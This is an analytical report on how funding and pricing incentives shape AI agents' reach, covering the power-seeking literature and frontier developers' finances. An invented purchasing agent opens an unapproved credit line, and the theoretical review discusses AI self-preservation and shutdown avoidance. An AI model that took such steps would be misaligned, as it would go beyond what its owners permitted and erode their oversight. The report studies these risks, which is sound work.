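# Investor and Developer Incentives and the Expanding Reach of AI Systems

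## What it means for an AI system to expand its reach

AI developers increasingly sell systems that act as well as answer questions. A customer gives one of these systems, which the industry calls agents, a task and some tools, and it works through many steps with limited supervision, running code, filling in forms, sending messages and placing orders. An agent's usefulness and the damage it can do both depend largely on what its owner lets it access. Investors, lenders, cloud suppliers and customers all gain when agents can do more with less supervision. It is a separate question whether the developers who take their money also track how far these systems extend and ever limit them, and discussing that question requires a term for what is expanding.

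In this report, an AI system's reach is everything it can affect, including the accounts, machines, money, computing power, copies of itself and people it can act on or through. In an invented example, a manufacturer gives an agent a company card with a monthly limit of $5,000 and tells it to keep the stockrooms supplied. The agent's reach takes five forms.

- Access to accounts and machines. The purchasing agent has a mailbox and a login at each supplier. A coding agent may have a company's servers.
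- Money and computing power. These belong together because an agent that can pay can rent servers, and more servers let it run faster or for longer.
- Copies and persistence, meaning how many instances of the system run and whether any of them continue after the task ends. Autonomous replication is the extreme case: the system can copy itself to new machines and keep itself running without human help.
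- Influence over people. If the agent talks a supplier's clerk into waiving a deposit, it has acted through the clerk.
- A part in building successor systems. The purchasing agent has none, but an agent that writes training code for the next model helps to shape systems that will have reach of their own. Recursive self-improvement is the point at which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human help.

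### Granted and unauthorised reach

In the tenth week, an order for motor parts would exceed the card's limit. The agent finds that the supplier offers trade credit and applies for it using the manufacturer's details. It obtains a second account that nobody approved, and the parts arrive on time.

The card is granted reach, because the customer deliberately provided it. The credit account is unauthorised reach. It is also power-seeking, which means acquiring or keeping access, resources or influence beyond what the assigned task needs or permits. Unauthorised reach and power-seeking usually occur together, but either can occur alone. If a supplier's checkout page opens a credit line by default on any large order, the agent could end up with an unapproved account it never sought. An agent with blanket permission to open accounts might open forty and use two, which is power-seeking within its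 permissions. These terms apply whether or not the agent has feelings or ambitions.

Capability, which is what a system can do when it tries, should also be distinguished from propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. A tester could measure the purchasing agent's capability by instructing it to obtain credit in a mock supplier's shop. To measure propensity, the tester would give the agent an ordinary order that happens to exceed the limit, without mentioning credit, and repeat the test many times. An agent may be able to open accounts but almost never do so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that experimenters often use proxies for propensity, such as whether a model resists shutdown.

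### The argument that power is useful for almost any goal

The worry that AI agents might extend their own reach predates today's commercial agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. Sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "drives", including self-protection and resource acquisition, that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an essay from Omohundro's firm Self-Aware Systems, adds that a system can guard against destruction by copying itself, and has reason to scatter the copies so that losing any one matters less.

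Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro with the idea but disliked the word "drive" because people file tax returns without feeling any drive to do so. Bostrom's version rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so an intelligent system won't necessarily care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The intermediate goals Bostrom lists are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition.

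Even a modest goal can give an agent an incentive to acquire more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that must make 32 paperclips. It could then use further resources to check the count repeatedly, since each check makes success slightly more certain. Similarly, a stockroom's shelves are never quite certain to stay full, and a second line of credit always improves the odds a little. But Bostrom's argument applies only if the extra resources have no relevant downside for the agent. Agents that lack easy ways to acquire resources, or that compete with others of similar strength, may not find acquisition worth the effort.

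### What Turner's theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this reasoning into mathematics. They work with Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite list of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state *s* is then how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

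$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *V\** is the highest total reward the agent can achieve starting from *s*. Subtracting *R(s)* excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without bound as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

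The theorem concerns what "most" reward functions favour, judged by reassigning the same rewards among different outcomes. Suppose an agent can choose between shutdown and a room with two places to settle, and rewards of 3, 2 and 1 are distributed among those three end states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible arrangements. In the other four, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does better by staying on. More generally, when one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, and some technical conditions hold, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a single outcome with many alternatives, so agents of this kind tend to avoid it. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the best policy under most reward functions avoids dying immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing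 like the game's score.

The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes completely. Trained systems rarely have optimal policies and most real tasks hide information, though later theorems, some by Turner, relax these assumptions. The theorem also weights every shuffle of a reward function equally, while developers try to pick a good reward function rather than choosing one at random. The move that leads to more power is not always the better one, either. In one of the paper's own examples, a position with power 3/4 is the better choice for only a third of reward functions, and a position with power 2/3 is better for the rest, because reaching the stronger position is a detour for most purposes. The claim most relevant to money and machines, that such agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, is a conjecture in the paper's discussion.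 Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) places the idea within a longer argument: by 2070, powerful agentic systems will be feasible to build; there will be strong incentives to build them; well-aligned ones will be much harder to make than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people; this will scale to the disempowerment of humanity; and that would be an existential catastrophe. The argument assumes agents that plan in pursuit of objectives, but they need not plan all the time or fit the textbook model of a utility maximiser. It also claims only that an agent already misbehaving in pursuit of a bad objective will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power, other things equal. The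 premise about incentives to build these systems concerns money, and it holds even if one doubts that misaligned systems will seek power.

### Objections and defences

Philosophers have since questioned whether agents will do what would help them achieve their goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that Bostrom's wording conflates or omits: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because doing so would conflict with other values. The argument for existential catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad finds no good case for it.

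Thorstad raises three objections to Turner's theorem. First, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, not seeking to disempower anyone. Second, its counting argument proves too much. Suppose the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The same argument then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. If agents would go there, developers have an easy fix. If a sensible agent would instead see that Dreamland is equivalent to shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. Third, an agent acts on the values it has, so the number of rearranged values it might have had is little help in predicting what it will do. For example, a person who would help an old woman across the street isn't likely to rob her just because someone with rearranged values would.

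The last two complaints seem strong. They mean that the theorem cannot give the probability that a particular trained system will seek power, because that depends on training and has to be studied empirically. Thorstad's informal evidence is weaker. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model now well behind the frontier, whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused with sensible reasons. An answer in a chat is weak evidence of how a model would act over a long task with real tools. Much of Thorstad's case also does not apply to the purchasing agent, which could open an unapproved credit account without anything like indifference to the fate of humanity.

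Others dispute narrower parts of the thesis. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, examined agents with randomly selected desires and found only biases towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that one can derive the direction of the incentive without assuming any distribution over goals, but it concedes that the direction without the magnitude establishes only an incentive and does not predict behaviour. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal has not failed to take the means to any goal it still has. Their argument is much less relevant to whether a system would open an account than to whether it would resist retraining.

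*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the most careful defence of the idea that they will, though only a partial one. It defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every option that another does and some besides, an agent that maximises expected utility and has random goals is strictly more likely to choose the position with more options. If the larger set of options extends the smaller in every direction, as it might when the agent gains an all-purpose resource such as money or computing power, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and would accept some small risk to get it. But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices, because agents want different kinds of power. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable has reason to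 guard against the few terrible ones, while one that is hard to please has reason to pursue the few it likes. The predictions are more precise when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, and weaker in a world with many other agents where seeking power is risky.

The purchasing agent operates in the crowded world. A second account would fit Tarsney's simple case if it were free and undetectable. With a real one, there is a chance that the finance department notices and switches the agent off, and then the theory supports no general conclusion. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) explicitly models the effect of such penalties. In its basic model, a misaligned system can trade for what it needs or steal it. The system gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade, and least from theft that is punished, so a credible threat of sanctions makes trade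 the rational choice. The model assumes that the system weighs incentives rationally, which trained systems may not do, and that someone detects the theft.

Taken together, this work gives a reason to check for power-seeking and very little basis for saying how much of it to expect.

### Growth through ordinary sales

Reach can also grow without any power-seeking. The manufacturer is pleased with the first quarter, so it raises the card's limit to $50,000 and lets the agent negotiate contracts. Its competitors buy the same agent. Within two years the developer's model places orders for ten thousand firms, though each firm approved only its own use and nobody approved the total. A single flaw in the model could disrupt all of them in the same week.

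Commercial incentives favour this path. Thompson observes that the more tasks people can delegate to AI systems, the stronger the incentive to create them, and adds that people may deliberately train systems to acquire resources where this makes the systems better at valuable work. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class the resulting dangers as systemic, because power concentrates and people grow dependent without any single system behaving badly. The question about developers therefore has two parts: whether they and their funders watch for systems that take reach nobody gave them, and whether anyone tracks the reach that developers and customers grant on purpose, which a developer diligent about the first could still overlook.

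The developers discussed here are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed the most; others include Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. A funder is anyone who finances their work. Shareholders own part of a company and profit if its value rises, while lenders mainly need it to stay solvent. Cloud suppliers rent out computing power, and some also invest in the developers that rent from them. These developers often sign a compute commitment, a multi-year contract for capacity that they may have to pay for even if they don't use it. Google DeepMind relies on its parent company, Alphabet. Governments and foundations also finance some developers. Customers are not counted as funders here, but most funders are counting on customers' payments.

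### Four tests of attention

Developers and investors often say they take such risks seriously, but it is hard to judge how much weight to give these statements. Four tests make this easier, and all four apply to both parts of the question.

A developer that attends to reach meets three tests. First, it defines reach precisely enough that two employees would agree on whether the second credit account counts, which a promise to avoid "harmful autonomy" does not do. Second, it measures how often the agent obtains unapproved accounts in trials and in real use, and how much money, how many machines and how many people its systems can act on with permission. Third, it sets a limit before the results come in and before a large customer asks for an exception. Funders can also meet these tests by asking for the figures or by writing a limit into the terms of an investment.

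The fourth test is whether someone acts when a system passes the limit, and it is the test most likely to cost money. Someone with the authority must withdraw access, delay a release or turn down a sale. In the manufacturer's case, that would mean closing the credit account and finding out why the agent opened it. Raising the card's limit so that the agent has no reason to open accounts would not pass, because it would authorise the extra reach without reducing the total, and could increase it.

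## How funders gain influence over AI developers

A frontier developer has to pay for months of training on rented or leased machines, and then test the model, before it can charge customers for it. It must also reserve computing capacity well in advance. Anthropic buys 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Suppliers want a firm promise in return, so the developer signs a compute commitment. It raises capital to show that it can pay, and then needs its revenue to grow before the capital runs out. Each step gives someone outside the company an interest in what it builds and how soon.

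Anthropic is the best illustration because it published its contracts in a prospectus, the document in which a company going public discloses its finances, control and risks. It filed the public version on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that it still held about $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments then. Most of the funders' money was there to cover future bills.

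### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press figures for those bills range from about $450 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because they include different things. The lowest comes from a Wall Street Journal report on a confidential draft. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) relays the Journal's reporting that this figure covers cloud agreements, and that adding leases on chips supplied by Broadcom takes the total above $600 billion. Reuters, also working from a confidential prospectus, reported $518 billion with six partners. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) lists the partners' amounts, which add up to that total. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for $413.7 billion of it, or about 80 per cent, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless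 of use.

The figures near $800 billion are outsiders' estimates. Anthropic redacted the total in its October filing, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that one estimate, MarketWatch's $807 billion, combines fixed obligations with spending that may never happen. Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November, and Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

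| Figure | Reported by | What it counts | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal, via Asianet Newsable | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years | Leaves out more than $160 billion of Broadcom leases |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, via CNA | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD | Leaves out about $86 billion with two smaller suppliers, Nscale and Lambda |
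| About $800 billion | Tom's Hardware, Mowshowitz, MarketWatch | Sums of the separate deals in the October filing | Not Anthropic's own total |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's filing, via Infobae | Purchases and leases to 2045, nearly all for computing | Leaves out $125–150 billion of Google chips expected in 2028–2031 |

The last row is the best guide to the whole, but it is not all firm. About $213.8 billion depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, which leaves roughly $680 billion. The payments also stretch over almost two decades. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the first twelve months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. (That second sum is close to the Journal's $450 billion only by coincidence.)

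### What a three-month delay costs

The 10 November filing shows that Anthropic owed $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, or about $17.7 billion a quarter if spread evenly. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was slightly less, at $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Based on the 2 November figures, payments then rise to an average of about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Anthropic has to close that gap by growing, raising more capital or using whatever rights it has to cancel.

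A fixed bill for machines also raises the cost of delaying a release. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that would, each quarter, bring in $6 billion of extra revenue and use machines that cost $4 billion. In testing, the model opens accounts that nobody approved, and the safety team asks for three months to find out why. If the developer rents its machines by the day, it can return them during the delay. It loses $6 billion of revenue but saves $4 billion, so the delay costs $2 billion. If it has to pay for the machines anyway, investigating the same fault costs $6 billion, three times as much.

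These invented numbers overstate the effect in one respect, because idle machines can do other work. Anthropic says it lacks the computing power to meet demand, so it could probably use much of the spare capacity to serve customers of its older models. If that earned $3 billion, the delay would cost $3 billion. Some postponed sales would also come in later. The pressure should therefore be weakest when demand exceeds capacity and strongest when demand is lower than expected.

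All of this is inferred from incentives. None of the reported contract terms lets a supplier set a release date, and a company with more than $130 billion in hand could afford a delay of this size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for a slower pace of capability improvements. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026) reported that he promised at the listing to take as long as necessary to be confident that systems are safe, and quoted him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". That promise applies whatever rivals do, whereas Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making a general slowdown depend on the rest of the industry joining in. A statement made on the day of a record share sale is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do under pressure. An actual delay, with its cost disclosed,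 would be much stronger evidence.

### What each kind of funding gives the funder

Votes and board seats are the most direct form of control, and Anthropic's largest suppliers have almost none. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and has an option to invest another $20 billion. Yet Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* (2026) reports that Amazon's shares carry no votes, its stake cannot exceed 12 per cent, and it has no board seat or observer. Google also holds non-voting shares, and the founders keep most of the votes, so any influence Amazon or Google has must come by other means.

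Funders can gain influence through the terms of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The holder collects interest and gains a stake if the company thrives. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of these notes to Broadcom to cover payments on leased equipment. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), citing Fortune, reports that the interest rate is 9 per cent, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and that the notes may then convert into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would add $400 million in interest a year. The discount would turn each $1 billion of debt into shares worth about $1.18 billion, at the expense of other shareholders. A delay long enough to miss the revenue conditions would make Anthropic's funding more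 expensive, which puts more concrete pressure on the company than investors' general wish for growth.

Funders can also release money in stages. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in installments of $5 billion, linked to milestones in computing capacity. Mint reports that Anthropic must meet these milestones, but *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, draws on Amazon's quarterly report to describe a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers capacity, which would leave Anthropic with no milestones to meet. In both accounts, the money arrives as computing capacity grows, and no reported milestone concerns safety or the permissions Anthropic gives its systems.

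Lenders care mostly about solvency, and a supplier can reassure them with a guarantee. In a $63 billion deal of October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference. If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $16.25 billion. The guarantee gives Broadcom much more reason to examine Anthropic's prospects, while the lenders have less reason to do so.

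Broadcom also joined AMD, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC in buying $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. All six companies make chips or sell computing power. OpenAI has similar ties. *SoftBank to Add $30 Billion Investment into OpenAI* (The Japan News, 2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. OpenAI planned at the same time to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Part of a supplier's investment thus returns to it as sales, and when the developer expands, the supplier profits from both its sales and its shares.

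A supplier may influence a developer most through its control over the supply of computing power. In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop competing models. Anthropic warned investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Some evidence suggests that this dependence has already affected its decisions. Anthropic reported that cloud partners had been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needed. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of computing power at short notice, at prices well above those of its long contracts. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also arranging to lease capacity in data centres dedicated to it, partly to rely less on suppliers that compete with it.

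Another supplier is SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in a post of 20 May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side may end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. This lets Anthropic stop paying for machines it does not want, but it also lets a competitor's owner withdraw them.

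Employees are funders of a sort, since they accept shares in place of some pay. A researcher whose savings are in company stock has a personal reason to care about the share price. Most existing holders of Anthropic shares must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, but employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Staff can also threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's did after its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. It is reasonable to suspect that owning shares makes employees less willing to support a delay, but the rules on selling those shares don't show whether it does.

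### SoftBank and OpenAI's restructuring

Evidence that a funder influenced a decision should include, besides an incentive, a demand or contract term, a decision that satisfies it, and some reason to think the developer would otherwise have acted differently. The funding of OpenAI in 2025 comes close to meeting this standard.

On 31 March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, and profit-sharing rules limited what investors could earn. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a first payment of $10 billion in April and a second that depended on whether OpenAI recapitalised, which meant replacing the rules on who receives profits, and in what order, with a more conventional set of shares. SoftBank would pay up to $30 billion more if OpenAI did this by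 the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026, and $10 billion more if it did not.

News reports differed on how much funding OpenAI would lose if it missed the deadline for its for-profit transition. Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025) said the round would shrink to $20 billion, while NBC Philadelphia's *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion* (2025) said it would shrink to $30 billion. SoftBank's terms explain most of the difference. If OpenAI missed the deadline, the two payments would total $20 billion, but other investors could still add up to $10 billion. OpenAI therefore stood to lose at least a quarter of the $40 billion.

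OpenAI changed its plans in May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control and that the commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. SoftBank accepted the change, NBC DFW reported. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, bringing its stake to about 11 per cent, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

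SoftBank's influence over the timing of OpenAI's restructuring is well documented. Reuters reported that OpenAI already had two years to restructure and that the new terms shortened this period. The case that SoftBank influenced the outcome is weaker. OpenAI had been planning to restructure before SoftBank set its condition, and it then kept the nonprofit in control without losing SoftBank's money. The written condition was about investors' claims on profits. It did not require the nonprofit to give up control, although the usual phrase in the press, "for-profit transition", suggested that it might. It also did not require OpenAI to release any particular model or give its agents more access.

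OpenAI met the condition, so it no longer applies, but SoftBank now has more money at risk. SoftBank completed another $30 billion investment on 1 October 2026, bringing its total to $64.6 billion for about 13 per cent of the company, according to CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI* (2026).

### Microsoft and the clause on artificial general intelligence

For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the provision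 through the companies' own statements.

The charter's definition is too loose to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in December 2024 that a confidential 2023 agreement used a financial test. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, which The Decoder put at about $100 billion. This is an odd measure of AI progress, because a system that could run factories and hire people unaided would fall short if the expected profits were too small.

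Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (2025). OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare it early, and Microsoft had one to resist. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman believed his company was close to AGI, while Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella doubted that anyone could achieve it.

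The two companies rewrote the terms on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI completed its restructuring. OpenAI (2025) listed the changes:

- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not specify.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
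- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft would hold about 27 per cent of the company.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again in April 2026. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030 regardless of what its technology achieves, up to a cap (Microsoft, 2026). The percentage, which press reports put at 20 per cent, stays the same. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032 but loses exclusivity, and OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is dead. That seems right for the revenue share and for the licence to models and products. The announcement does not mention the confidential research methods, so it is unclear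 whether a panel could still cut off Microsoft's access to those before 2030.

The contract clearly influenced where OpenAI could sell. According to The Decoder, the renegotiation began because OpenAI wanted to offer products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would breach their agreement. Microsoft objected without going to court, and OpenAI won the freedom to use other clouds. There is much less evidence of influence over what OpenAI builds. The reported dispute over AGI concerned rights and payments. Except possibly for the unspecified guardrails, nothing in the published terms called for restricting highly autonomous systems if they arrived.

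### Developers with a parent, a founder or a state behind them

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories get their budgets from their parent companies and need no outside investors of their own, so an investor such as SoftBank cannot attach a deadline to their funding. Investors instead put pressure on them indirectly, through the parent company's share price and its executives' product plans. The parent companies' own money is also limited. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI infrastructure in 2026.

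Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, has an unusual hedge against losing AI customers to Anthropic because it owns part of that company. Its stake was worth more than $100 billion at Anthropic's offering price. If Google DeepMind delayed a model and customers moved to Anthropic, Alphabet would recover part of the loss through its shares and its sales of computing power to Anthropic. In principle, this reduces the financial cost to Alphabet of caution at Google DeepMind. There is no public evidence that Alphabet's executives reason this way, and neither Alphabet nor Meta has published the conditions on which it funds its laboratories.

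xAI is funded by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which raised $75 billion in its own listing in June 2026. Musk has to persuade fewer outsiders than Altman or Amodei does when he moves money and machines within the group. Commercial interest still appears to matter, since SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI, in agreements that could be worth up to $120.5 billion by 2029. SpaceX also uses the same data centres to support its own models.

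In China, large technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance fund their own AI models, much as Alphabet does. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which financed it, and Zhipu AI has taken money from both local government funds and private investors. Outsiders can only guess at these funders' priorities from who they are. A hedge fund's founder may not need quick revenue, and a state investor may care more about national self-sufficiency than profit. Far less is known publicly about the terms of this funding than about Anthropic's, so it is hard to say whether it makes developers more or less cautious.

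### Market pressure in late 2026

Developers' commitments grew through the autumn of 2026 while investors became more nervous. Tom's Hardware reported widespread doubts about an AI bubble. Infobae reported that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and that its operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic could still raise money. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the company sold shares at $83, above the range it had set, and that they closed their first day 17 per cent higher, even as American indexes hit seven-month lows. But the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options, which was less than the $2 trillion under discussion in early October.

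OpenAI cannot yet draw on the public market in this way. It filed confidentially for a listing, but Altman then said the listing would not happen in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI has promised $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud business alone.

Much of the money now comes from borrowing, sometimes by the funders themselves. SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, mainly to invest in OpenAI, and in September 2026 it raised $11.1 billion in the largest sale of high-yield corporate bonds on record. If a developer fell short financially, the losses could reach well beyond its shareholders. According to UA.News, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, said that supplier guarantees such as Broadcom's may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

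Tighter credit could lead a developer to postpone or cancel capacity where its contracts allow, which would slow the development of its systems. Alternatively, the developer could release and sell its systems sooner to cover the payments it cannot avoid. Anthropic said in September that it could not avoid about four-fifths of the spending it had planned with its six main partners.

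## Why systems with wider reach earn more

A developer with bills like Anthropic's needs its revenue to grow quickly, and the usual way of charging businesses for agents ties that growth to reach. The developer counts the tokens, or fragments of words, that its model reads and writes for a customer, and charges a set price per million. Revenue is then roughly

$$\text{revenue}=\text{tasks}\times\text{computing per task}\times\text{price}$$

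with tokens as the measure of computing. In August 2025 most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that built its models into their own products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, and such companies generally pay by the token.

Competition and better hardware tend to push the price per token down, so a developer that wants to grow has to increase the number of tasks its systems do and the tokens they use on each. Wider permissions can increase both. An agent with more logins can take on more kinds of task. If it can also compare quotes or test its own work, it uses more tokens on each task. If it doesn't stop for approval, it finishes sooner and can start another.

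### What an approval costs

Suppose an employee of the manufacturer from the earlier example hands orders to the purchasing agent throughout an eight-hour day. Each step takes the agent one minute and uses 20,000 tokens. At $5 per million tokens, a step costs ten cents.

In the cautious version, an order takes 20 steps and the agent asks for approval before each one. The employee takes five minutes to reply, including one minute spent reading the request, so an order takes two hours. In the other version, the agent never asks for approval. It is also allowed to get quotes from other suppliers, which adds ten steps, but an order takes only half an hour.

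| | Approval at every step | No approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in eight hours | 4 | 16 |
| Steps per order | 20 | 30 |
| Developer's revenue per order | $2 | $3 |
| Developer's revenue per day | $8 | $48 |
| Cost of the employee's reading time per day, at $40 an hour | $53.33 | $0 |
| Customer's total cost per order | $15.33 | $3 |

The developer's revenue rises sixfold because the agent handles four times as many orders and uses 50 per cent more computing on each. The employee's time was much more expensive than the tokens, so the manufacturer's cost per order falls by about 80 per cent. The manufacturer therefore has its own reason to drop the approvals.

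These invented numbers assume that the manufacturer has 16 orders to place. If it has only four, the developer's revenue rises from $8 to $12. A flat monthly fee can reverse the incentive, because a busier agent costs the developer more without bringing in more revenue, at least until the customer reaches a usage cap and upgrades. The table also leaves out the cost of mistakes, which matters a great deal to the argument that safety attracts customers.

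### Permissions as a selling point

Developers have steadily expanded what customers can let AI systems do. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", in which a model reads a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Later that year OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, connect to outside accounts such as email and file storage, and buy goods from some Etsy sellers within the chat. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks before it edits files or runs commands, but users can turn the prompts off with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions". Presumably the option exists because enough customers find the prompts a nuisance.

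Ordinary users began to grant this kind of access in large numbers at the start of 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). They let agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw manage their calendars, read and write their files, and control their browsers. The journalist who wrote the article had covered cybersecurity for years and was wary of doing the same, but a month after starting had agents sorting email, filling in expense reports and booking hair appointments.

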